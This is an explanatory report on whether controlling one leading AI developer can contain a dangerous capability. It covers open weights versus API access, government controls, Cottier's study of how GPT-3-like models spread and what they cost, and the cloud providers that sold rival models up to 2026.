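# The spread of large language models across developers and cloud providers, and whether controlling one developer can contain a capability

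## The argument for controlling one developer, and what it assumes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, one piece at a time, which text is likely to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many programs that write software or search documents. Some officials and researchers fear that a model will eventually give its users a dangerous capability, such as the skill to make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. One proposal is to control the developer (the organisation that trains the model) that first produces such a model. People disagree about whether this can keep the capability out of general reach when many other organisations train models and a few very large cloud companies sell rival models side by side.

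### What goes into a model, and who holds it

To train a model, a developer needs training compute, data, code and skilled staff. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is expensive because thousands of specialised chips have to run for weeks or months. The data are mostly text and computer code. The developer's own code runs the training and contains its training methods, and the staff know how to keep a training run from failing. In a May 2026 essay on competition between the United States and China, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, called compute the most important ingredient of a frontier model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of compute with better methods, which raise algorithmic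 efficiency by reducing the training compute needed to reach the same capability.

Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers, which are stored in a file. Anyone with the file can copy it, run the model on a sufficiently large machine, and change the model's behaviour with further training. A developer that lets anyone download the file has released an open-weight model. With API access, users send text over the network and get text back, while the weights stay with the developer or a host. The operator can therefore apply safeguards (refusal training, filters, account checks, monitoring), close an account, or switch the model off. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters and account checks and try to train away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall copies that others have made. A rival with only API access can still collect the model's answers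 and train its own model on them, which developers call distillation.

A hyperscale cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or Alibaba Cloud, rents out computing from very large data centres. It rents chips to developers who want to train models, and it runs finished models, often from several competing developers, for customers. Most users need such a host because the models are so large. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, these take up 350 gigabytes, more than four times the memory of the best AI chip of 2022. Renting makes it much easier to get enough hardware. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) estimated that an open model of GPT-3's size would run on eight rented chips for less than $20 an hour.

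### Forms that control can take

The most drastic way to control a leading developer is to nationalise it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said it might be better if a government built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), though he thought this unlikely on the present course. Futurism reported the remark in March 2026 in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Milder measures are more likely in most democracies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and compute allocation, and argues that nationalisation in this looser sense has already begun.

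Such means do not necessarily bind developers. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, described a US executive order that invites developers to let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before release, but allows them to decline. The discussion of *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington may come to control AI laboratories, distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it. A government with five per cent of the shares may control nothing, while one that can forbid exports may have a great deal of control without owning any shares.

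A leading developer can also voluntarily pause training or deployment until it has better protection. It can instead make a restricted release, giving only chosen users access to the finished model. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model strong at finding software flaws. A government can also act against one firm's model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

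Containment depends partly on what remains after each measure. After a restricted release or an order against one model, the weights still exist and can be stolen. If a developer pauses before training, there are no weights to steal, but the methods remain, and staff who know them can change employers.

### The argument and the objection

Containment means keeping a capability within a chosen set of holders for a stated time. Call that time *T*. People who favour control of the leading developer seldom write their argument out, but it seems to need at least this much:

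1. The leading developer alone has a model with the dangerous capability.
2. No other developer will build such a model by its own work before *T* has passed.
3. Nobody outside the chosen holders can obtain the capability from elsewhere before then, whether through stolen weights, distillation, published methods or a host that sells access.
4. Therefore whoever controls the leading developer decides who has the capability until *T*.

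The argument also assumes that the control works on the developer itself. If it does, and all three premises hold, the conclusion looks safe. Premise 2 is the hardest to be sure of, because it depends on what rivals do once the control is in force. A trailing developer may owe part of its progress to fast-following, which means drawing on the leader's models, methods or results. A developer that depends on this will slow down when it can no longer see the leader's work. But rivals may also speed up. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined a merger of all Western AGI projects, which would pool their chips and so appear to lengthen their lead over China. It left the net effect open, because the merger might also prompt China to centralise its own work and provoke earlier and more serious attempts to steal the weights.

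The usual objection is based on the number of developers and hosts. If several developers have already reached the capability, premise 1 is false. If others are close behind, premise 2 fails soon after. Hosts weaken premise 3, because a customer whom one company turns away can use another company's catalogue, or rent chips and run an open-weight model. They also weaken premise 2, because a newcomer can rent chips instead of building a data centre. Burtell and Woodside made an early version of this case. They observed that training a model like GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, which was too expensive for hobbyists but affordable for many corporations, nearly all governments, many universities and perhaps some well-funded terrorist groups.

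In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic applied the objection to a particular order, writing that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the level of capability that had apparently alarmed the government. If correct, this refutes premise 1, which is enough to defeat the argument. But the claim comes from a company that had just lost its newest product, and the government has not made the order public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes.

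Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* puts open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading laboratories. Its case for nationalisation rests on the two firms' doubtful finances, so the short lead does not weaken it. The short lead would be a problem for anyone who wanted to nationalise the same firms to contain a capability, because competitors could soon match it.

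The number of other developers and hosts is, by itself, a weak objection. The argument depends on the best model that someone outside the control can build or use, and on how good that model is at the dangerous task in particular. If twenty other developers are all two years behind, the argument still holds for any *T* under two years, but if even one is only a month behind, it fails for any *T* longer than a month. Similarly, a hundred hosts selling a weak model do not make the dangerous capability available. A rival close to the leader in general ability may or may not have the specific skill that prompted the control.

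### Preventing, delaying, and improving conduct

Much disagreement about control arises because people confuse three aims: preventing a capability from ever reaching the general public, delaying its arrival, and improving the conduct of whoever has it first.

Controlling one developer can prevent a capability permanently only if the premises hold indefinitely, because prevention fails as soon as a single rival gains the capability. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency tend to make a given capability affordable to more organisations over time. Eventually one of those organisations will be outside the controls, unless the controls have expanded to cover them all.

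Delay asks for less, but people often miscount it. They take the lag, the time between one model reaching a level of capability and another reaching it, and treat the whole of it as the gain from control. Let *r* be the date on which the leader would have put the capability on general offer if left alone, and *f* the date on which the first other source would have appeared anyway. Let *g* be the date on which another source appears when the leader is under control. Then

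gain from control = *g* − min(*r*, *f*).

Suppose, hypothetically, that the leading developer would release a capability in month 2 and a rival would release it in month 9 regardless. Controlling the leader then delays the capability's release by seven months. If the rival relied on the leader's published work and now needs until month 12, the delay is ten months. If the control alarms the rival into releasing in month 6, the delay is four months. If the leader would have withheld the model for a year anyway, and the rival would still release in month 9, the control adds no delay.

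Controlling one developer may aim at better conduct, meaning that the first developer to reach a capability tests its model, guards the weights, and slows down when the tests go badly. This aim can succeed even if everyone else catches up a year later. Forethought argues for a long lead on these grounds, because a developer that is well ahead has time to stop when stopping matters most. But the aim fails if control causes the developer to lose its lead.

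Anthropic used that possibility to explain a change in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version describes a "collective action problem": if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the least careful will "set the pace" and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument depends on how other developers behave, so it would have force even if no weights ever leaked. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling models, and Anthropic concedes in a later edition that the situation has not yet arisen. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research institute GovAI, raised the concern that other companies would use the change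 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, it would mean that Anthropic's restraint had been helping to maintain standards elsewhere, which is a point in favour of the older policy.

### The "proliferation problem" of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early statement of the difficulty. Contributors to the white paper came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It uses "frontier AI" more narrowly than is now common, to mean highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It argues that such models pose three problems for a regulator: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a deployed model are hard to make reliable, and models proliferate.

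Their case for the last of these begins with cost. The most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to create, while running a finished model cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse one than could make one. They then named the routes by which a capability gets out. A developer may publish the weights. Others may reproduce the result, and Anderljung and colleagues judged that this commonly happened within one to two years even when the original was available only through an API, because many of the best models relied on simple methods and freely available data. Or a thief may take the weights, which can happen before the developer has released anything. They gave five examples:

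| Original | What followed | Time | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (NVIDIA, images of faces) | Public use of the released model | Immediate | Open release |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, protein structures) | OpenFold | About 2 years | Replication |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind) | About 7 months | A rival's own model |
| LLaMA (Meta) | Weights on public websites | About 1 week | Leak |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca (Stanford) | About 3 months | Distillation |

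The authors warned that these cases were not necessarily typical. In all of them the capability did spread, so they can't be used to estimate how often a capability does not spread. The times also measure different things. DeepMind apparently had Gopher seven months after GPT-3 was announced, but that interval doesn't show how much OpenAI's paper helped DeepMind. Alpaca was an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600, which doesn't establish that it matched ChatGPT.

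For anyone who hopes to control one developer, the problems described in the white paper are more troubling together than separately. If dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly, a developer may learn that it should have contained a model only after others have downloaded, reproduced or stolen it, so control would have to begin before anyone knew it was necessary.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety standards for every developer of such models, not just one firm, with registration, reporting and perhaps licences. They compared releasing weights to disclosing a computer security flaw, which researchers keep quiet until the affected company has had time to repair it. The comparison supports delaying a release, provided that somebody uses the time to prepare for it.

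### What kinds of evidence bear on the premises

Case histories of the models that came after GPT-3 can show which organisations built something comparable, and how much money and how many chips and staff they needed. This evidence bears on premise 2, at least for the technology of those years. Data on the cloud market can show where a customer can run a given model and which companies could refuse to let them. Researchers can use formal and statistical models to estimate how fast a capability would spread if costs fell and knowledge leaked at stated rates, but the estimates are only as reliable as those rates.

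Researchers have also directly measured how far other developers have lagged, using tests the researchers chose, but these measurements do not explain the lag. Reports of leaks, theft and copying bear on premise 3. One good report establishes that a route exists, but not how often people use it. Restrictions that firms and governments have imposed on a model, or on chips and cloud access, come closest to testing the whole argument, but nobody can observe the same months without the restriction. Expert scenarios cover events that have not happened, such as a long halt by all the leading developers, and record what informed people expect the rivals to do.

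## Case histories: who built models like GPT-3 by 2022, and what it took

OpenAI twice tried to slow the spread of its language models. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. It released a small version immediately, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had trained a copy, using free computing that Google gave researchers, and put it online. One of them told Toby Shevlane, who wrote a doctoral thesis on these releases, that a high school student with enough money could do the same using training code that NVIDIA later published.

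OpenAI was stricter with GPT-3. In May 2020 it announced the model with a paper describing the design, but it released no weights, training software or smaller versions. That summer it began giving approved users access through an API. The approach relied on the high cost of training. GPT-3 had taken about a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-2, so the weights looked like the hardest part for a malicious group to recreate. Some researchers who worried about risk thought publishing the paper was more dangerous than releasing the weights would have been, because it showed every other developer how much a model improves just from more compute and data.

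### The field in September 2022

The fullest account of what followed GPT-3 is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022. By September 2022, at least twelve developers or partnerships, including OpenAI, had announced a model of roughly GPT-3's scale. The table lists the main ones and two weaker models that Cottier also studied, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B. Many of the compute figures are his estimates, and a dash marks a point his survey leaves open.

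| Model | Developer (country) | Published | Weights (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Whose computers | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI (US) | May 2020 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Microsoft | No outsiders; API |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and partners (China) | April 2021 | 207 | 5 × 10²² | Peng Cheng Laboratory | No outsiders |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 204 | Disputed: 5 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ | Naver | No outsiders |
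| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | 178 | Above 10²³ | – | No outsiders; API |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA (US) | October 2021 | 530 | Above 10²³ | NVIDIA | No outsiders |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 | 245 | 3.5 × 10²³ | Inspur | No outsiders; API |
| Gopher | DeepMind (UK) | December 2021 | 280 | 5.8 × 10²³ | Google | No outsiders |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | December 2021 | 260 | Probably near GPT-3's | Partly Peng Cheng Laboratory | No outsiders |
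| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI (volunteers in several countries) | February 2022 | 20 | 5 to 9 × 10²² | CoreWeave | Anyone |
| PaLM | Google (US) | April 2022 | 540 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Google | No outsiders |
| OPT-175B | Meta (US) | May 2022 | 175 | Above 10²³ | Meta | Researchers Meta approved |
| YaLM-100B | Yandex (Russia) | June 2022 | 100 | Above 10²³ | Yandex | Anyone |
| BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face (France and others) | July 2022 | 176 | Above 10²³ | French state | Anyone |
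| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University with Zhipu.AI (China) | August 2022 | 130 | Above 10²³ | Zhipu.AI paid | Applicants, or anyone |

Size alone is a poor guide to ability. PanGu-α has more weights than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on about 40 billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that PanGu-α was clearly the weaker model. The entry for GLM-130B is vague because Cottier lists it among the models that anyone could download but also reports that Tsinghua still required an application. His survey omits YaLM-100B.

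The weights of such models stayed out of general reach for two years, even as many companies learned to make them. As the last column shows, no developer is known to have given outsiders the weights of a model on this scale before May 2022. Some developers wanted to sell access or keep an advantage over competitors, and Google, DeepMind and OpenAI also cited the risk of misuse. Containment therefore depended on eight developers or partnerships each withholding its weights, and OpenAI could make that decision for only one of them.

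The withholding of weights ended when newcomers trained and released their own models, partly in protest. Meta complained in its OPT-175B paper that restricted access kept researchers from studying how such models work and from reducing their bias and toxicity. BigScience, an open collaboration of academic and industrial researchers, made a similar complaint when it released BLOOM.

### Seven months and twenty-three months

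Cottier spent about 500 hours on the study and consulted roughly thirty experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was trained to predict text, used all its weights for every token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He examined nine models closely, including GPT-3. Seven met the definition, while PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B did not. A quicker survey of all models announced up to 1 September 2022 found thirteen that qualified.

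He distinguished four ways an organisation can acquire a model, dataset or idea that another already has. In open publication, the makers release it. In replication, which he defined more narrowly than most people do, someone trains a new model from scratch on an identical design and gets within 2 per cent of the original's scores on the same tests. In incremental research, someone makes a fairly small change to a known method and produces something comparable or better. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently. He left out leaks and espionage because he knew of no case involving a GPT-3-like model.

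DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. Meta announced OPT-175B about 23 months after the paper. Cottier considered it the first successful replication of GPT-3 and the first equally good model whose weights outsiders could obtain.

The second figure, 23 months, is uncertain because it depends on counting OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3. On the fourteen tests that Cottier compared, OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent below GPT-3 on average, which only just met his definition. People who used both models complained that Meta's was much worse in practice. When readers raised this, Cottier replied that with hindsight he probably wouldn't have classed OPT-175B as a successful replication. In January 2023 he added a note to the study saying that OPT-175B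 and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. If so, it took longer than 23 months for an open model to match GPT-3. The next candidate is GLM-130B, which he thought was probably better than GPT-3, and which appeared in August 2022, after about 27 months.

The seven-month figure also depends on the starting date. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before announcing it. By that estimate, OpenAI finished its model about fourteen months before DeepMind finished its own.

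Cottier knew of only two serious attempts to copy GPT-3 exactly, by Meta and EleutherAI. He classed the nine GPT-3-like models that preceded Meta's OPT-175B as incremental research. Gopher was larger, Jurassic-1-Jumbo used a bigger vocabulary, and several Asian models worked mainly in Chinese or Korean. A company that can replicate a rival's model generally has more to gain from building one that is better or different. This makes little difference to containment, since a different model may provide the same capability. But it does mean that the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B partly measure how long it took for anyone to want a free copy.

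### What a copy cost

Cottier compared the resources used to develop GPT-3 and OPT-175B. The brackets give his 90 per cent intervals, the ranges he thought 90 per cent likely to contain the true figure.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All compute, including trials and failed runs | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
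| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

On these estimates, the final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mostly because of better chips. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which cost about the same to rent but could be up to six times as efficient for this work. Meta also seems to have kept its chips busier, reaching 47 per cent of their theoretical maximum speed, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-3, though developers don't all measure this in the same way.

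A team's skill affects the bill too, and Cottier built a small model to show by how much:

total compute budget = *K* × *Q* × *p* × *d* ÷ *u*

*Q* is the number of operations in the final run, and *p* is the list price of renting a chip, per operation. *K* is the project's total compute divided by the compute in its final run, so it rises with every experiment and failure. *d* is the share of the list price that the team pays, and *u* is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves. For GPT-3, at Google Cloud's 2022 price for an A100, *Q* × *p* is about $0.8 million.

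A leading laboratory that owns its chips and nearly knows the recipe might have *K* = 2, *d* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.5, and so need about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips for a year might have *K* = 5, *d* = 0.63 and *u* = 0.3, and need about $8.6 million. Allowing some margin, Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could have matched GPT-3 by May 2022 with $2 million. With $10 million, a team of four could have done it if its members had a combined two years' experience training models with at least a billion weights. He was 70 per cent confident that this was roughly accurate, but warned that his cost model was too simple in several ways. He also thought that such a team could not get $10 million unless it worked at a company's AI laboratory or found a sponsor.

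Then DeepMind published a method that lowered the cost again. In March 2022 it described Chinchilla, for which it had used as much compute as for Gopher but a much smaller model and far more text. Chinchilla significantly outperformed Gopher. DeepMind also fitted a formula for a model's prediction error, *L*, when the model has *N* weights and has trained on *D* tokens:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

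Training a model takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per training token. GPT-3's 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens give a prediction error of about 2.00. Cottier found that the combination needing the least compute for the same error was 15 billion weights and 1.17 trillion tokens. It takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. He estimated that the final training run would cost about $290,000 for a developer with its own chips and just under $1 million for one that rented them at list price. These figures are rough because models with equal prediction error aren't necessarily equally useful. Training costs kept falling in later years.

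### What held developers back

Cottier judged that the biggest obstacle for developers was access to compute, followed by finding people with the right expertise, and that data and ideas mattered much less. He estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81, and that OpenAI spent only about $660,000 to produce GPT-3's raw training text. Developers didn't need another major insight once OpenAI had published its paper.

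Cottier acknowledged that salaries understate how scarce the people were. Splitting one training run across hundreds of chips is a speciality, and about 40 per cent of the people on these teams worked on this kind of engineering. A researcher who trained large models told him that universities struggle to hire such engineers, and that the work doesn't suit doctoral students' skills or incentives. Only laboratories with teams of ten or more had built models like GPT-3, with the possible exception of BLOOM, which recruited from a large pool of volunteers.

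The largest developers, Google and DeepMind, already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, and Cottier thinks they lacked only the conviction that it would be worth having. A former Google engineer told him that laboratories like Google's clearly had the resources to build one before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, and it caught up quickly once it decided to compete.

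### How the know-how spread

Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped up its imitators, which makes sense if the strongest rivals lacked conviction. OpenAI had tried to avoid publicity. It deliberately wrote a dull paper and skipped its usual blog post, and for about six weeks few people searched for the model. OpenAI kept the weights to itself, but in July 2020 users of its new API began posting demonstrations on Twitter of GPT-3 writing working software. Within about two weeks, Google searches rose from 1 or 2 per cent of their peak to the peak.

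How much difference this made is uncertain, though there is evidence of fast-following. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement was responsible. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The timing also suggests some influence. A year passed before anyone else announced a GPT-3-like model, and then several appeared in quick succession, which is what we would expect if the projects had started in response to GPT-3.

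A developer that had decided to build a model like GPT-3 could learn a good deal from papers. In all nine cases, the makers published the model's design and training settings, such as how sharply to adjust the weights at each step. Finding good settings takes many trial runs. Cottier estimated that a paper listing them all saves an imitator 8 per cent of its compute (interval: 1 to 20 per cent). EleutherAI took its settings from GPT-3's because it lacked the resources to search for its own, and Cottier thought this had saved it about a month.

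Developers needed working software, which papers don't supply and OpenAI had not released for GPT-3. NVIDIA supplied much of it. In 2019 it published the code for a model, Megatron, based heavily on the openly available GPT-2. In April 2021 NVIDIA and its partners described how to combine several ways of dividing a model among thousands of chips, and released software for doing so, Megatron-LM. AI21 Labs, EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all built on that software. Cottier thought that if OpenAI had published its own code, EleutherAI would have finished two months earlier but Meta only two weeks earlier, because Meta had more engineers to write the code themselves.

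Along with OPT-175B, Meta released its training code and the team's logbook, which research papers usually leave out. The logbook records about eleven weeks of crashes, hardware failures, restarts and changes of settings. It is probably the most useful kind of document for an inexperienced team, because it shows how people recover when a training run goes wrong. Cottier expected the published code to help many academic and independent researchers, but to speed up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they already had their own code.

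Developers shared data in the same way. EleutherAI assembled the Pile, a large collection of text, without any funding. It trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, and Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B. Researchers also shared some know-how in conversation. Stella Biderman, one of EleutherAI's leaders, said that her colleagues had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic before they started.

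Small groups still lacked chips, so they relied on sponsors. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, wanted to test its hardware and learn what people need to train large models. EleutherAI said the company would supply enough chips for a GPT-3-scale model, and in return the volunteers would thank it prominently, make a cheaper version of the model and publish the weights. No money changed hands. French research agencies gave BigScience about $3.4 million worth of time on a state supercomputer, and the start-up Zhipu.AI paid for the training of Tsinghua's GLM-130B. Cottier ranked sponsorship second among the accelerating factors and open training software third.

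### Diffusion cascades and delayed papers

Cottier calls the whole process a "diffusion cascade". It starts when one organisation has a model that others lack the full knowledge or the means to make. Other groups then publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of method, each of which makes the next project easier, until some of them can produce the original model without having received it. For example, OpenAI's release of GPT-2 helped NVIDIA write software that others later used to imitate GPT-3. Among these inputs, Cottier ranked open software as most important, then the details that accumulate across many papers, then datasets and smaller models.

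Cascades are a serious problem for anyone trying to contain a capability by controlling one developer, because most of the useful pieces came from organisations that did not have the leading model. An order in 2020 that stopped OpenAI from publishing papers and offering its API would not have stopped NVIDIA from releasing its software or EleutherAI from releasing its data.

Leading developers can still slow a cascade by publishing late. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have had the GPT-3 paper ready four months sooner, and that DeepMind could have published on Gopher nine months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model. An OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that the company had delayed its paper because of worries about artificial general intelligence, but added, "it's months, it doesn't really count". Another worry was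 that a rival might publish first. Cottier believed that both delays had probably slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models significantly, but he didn't quantify the effect. He estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, nobody else would have matched GPT-3 for about another six months, which suggests that a longer delay would have slowed the spread more.

Secrecy makes it harder to decide which developer to control. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 for a year before it told the public. A government that looked at published models in early 2021 would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI alone was in the lead.

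### How far the cases support control

Suppose GPT-3's abilities had been dangerous and a government had forbidden OpenAI to open its API in the summer of 2020. In August 2021, AI21 Labs began offering Jurassic-1-Jumbo to anyone who signed up. If AI21 had kept to that date, the order would have delayed public access by a little over a year. The delay would have been longer if AI21 had needed GPT-3's example, and shorter if DeepMind had chosen to release Gopher before then. A year is a useful delay, but it would have depended on the choices of companies the order did not cover, some of them in other countries.

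The cases give more support to a control aimed at organisations without much money. Rethink Priorities is 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a company that works on machine learning and has more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included one. AI21 Labs, a comparatively small developer, had raised $34.5 million. No university, volunteer group or state laboratory is known to have built one alone. Burtell and Woodside had judged that many universities and nearly all governments could afford to, and they may well have been right. The institutions that had the money either didn't want such a model enough or couldn't assemble the people to build it.

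This barrier applied to training a model, not to running one whose weights someone else had released. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skill and means to run a GPT-3-like model independently after May 2022. Renting enough hardware to run BLOOM for a day cost about $240. In that time BLOOM could generate about 150 million words, which would have cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API. A top computer science graduate who had taken one relevant course could set BLOOM up in about three months.

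EleutherAI is the hardest case to interpret. It was founded to replicate GPT-3, but it stopped at a model with about a ninth as many weights, GPT-NeoX-20B. Black, Biderman and colleagues described the model in *GPT-NeoX-20B* as the largest dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with public weights that they knew of. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources 20 Billion Parameter AI Language Model GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) put its accuracy on several common tests between that of Curie and that of DaVinci, two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold. On one set of mathematics problems, it beat the full GPT-3.

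What EleutherAI's members told Cottier suggests that the group stopped at a smaller model than GPT-3 more for lack of chips than by choice. Sid Black, who did most of the work, said that they had become "bottlenecked by compute" and would probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more. When pressed, he put the chance that the team had enough skill at 40 to 50 per cent. Cottier's own confidence varied between parts of the study, from 65 per cent in one place to "more than 20%" in another. Under either explanation, the smaller model is weak evidence of the limits of what volunteers can do. If a few part-time volunteers needed only a more generous sponsor, the barrier was a decision by one cloud company, and another company could have decided differently.

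Cottier chose the nine cases because they were prominent, so they can't show how often organisations try to match a leading model and fail, since failures seldom produce a paper. They also can't reveal secret projects. Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had trained such models, but knew of no example. A reader of the study guessed that Anthropic, whose founders included people who had made GPT-3, had privately matched it by the middle of 2021. Nobody reported a theft of such a model in those years, but thieves may not have thought GPT-3 worth the trouble. Other models' weights leaked later.

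Cases built around a single model also can't show how long the next one would take to spread. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, and much smaller groups had similar systems within months, including Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download. GPT-3's two years would have been a poor guide to how long OpenAI's image model would stay exclusive. Cottier attributed the quick spread to cost. Stable Diffusion took about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, and its makers used chips about six times as efficient, so he roughly estimated that it was 36 times cheaper to train.

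## The cloud market: where models run and what a provider can refuse

A cloud company may supply the chips to train a model, to run it for customers, or both. It can refuse either, which may let it block a dangerous model. It can also undermine a developer's refusal to serve a customer by selling that customer a rival's model.

### From one cloud to several

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer in Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran its API there too. In September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which let it use the model in its own products. OpenAI (2020) said that customers could go on using its API as before, so Microsoft was not the only seller. Whichever company a customer dealt with, the model ran on Microsoft's computers, so Microsoft could in principle have switched it off for everyone.

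SiliconANGLE's *Who will win the battle for AI in the cloud?* surveyed the market in November 2023. By then, Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which was to build its next models on Amazon's chips, and Google had followed with $2 billion for Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock, a service that sells access to many developers' models, offered models from Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Cohere, Stability AI and Meta, but not from OpenAI. Google's equivalent had more than 100 models.

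OpenAI's contract with Microsoft kept it tied to Azure for longer. Under terms that Microsoft (2025) published in October 2025, OpenAI could sell some products on other clouds, but any API product it developed with another company had to stay on Azure. The two companies dropped that condition in April 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud, although Azure would normally get new ones first. The amendment partly reflected deals that OpenAI already had with Amazon and Google, which Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

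GPT-5.5 went on general sale in Bedrock a month later (InfoQ, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026), and Amazon added the GPT-5.6 models in July (Amazon, 2026). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Microsoft began offering it through a limited access programme. Amazon opened it to its customers on 8 September (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for businesses, offered it to selected customers. In October even Google, whose Gemini models compete with GPT, began a private trial of Astra and two cheaper OpenAI models (Help Net Security, *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, 2026).

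The table shows what the three largest clouds sold in October 2026.

| Models | Amazon Web Services | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes; Astra at first with limited access | Selected customers |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes; Mythos Preview for selected customers |
| Gemini (Google) | No | No | Yes |
| Llama (Meta) and Mistral | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
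| Chinese open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |

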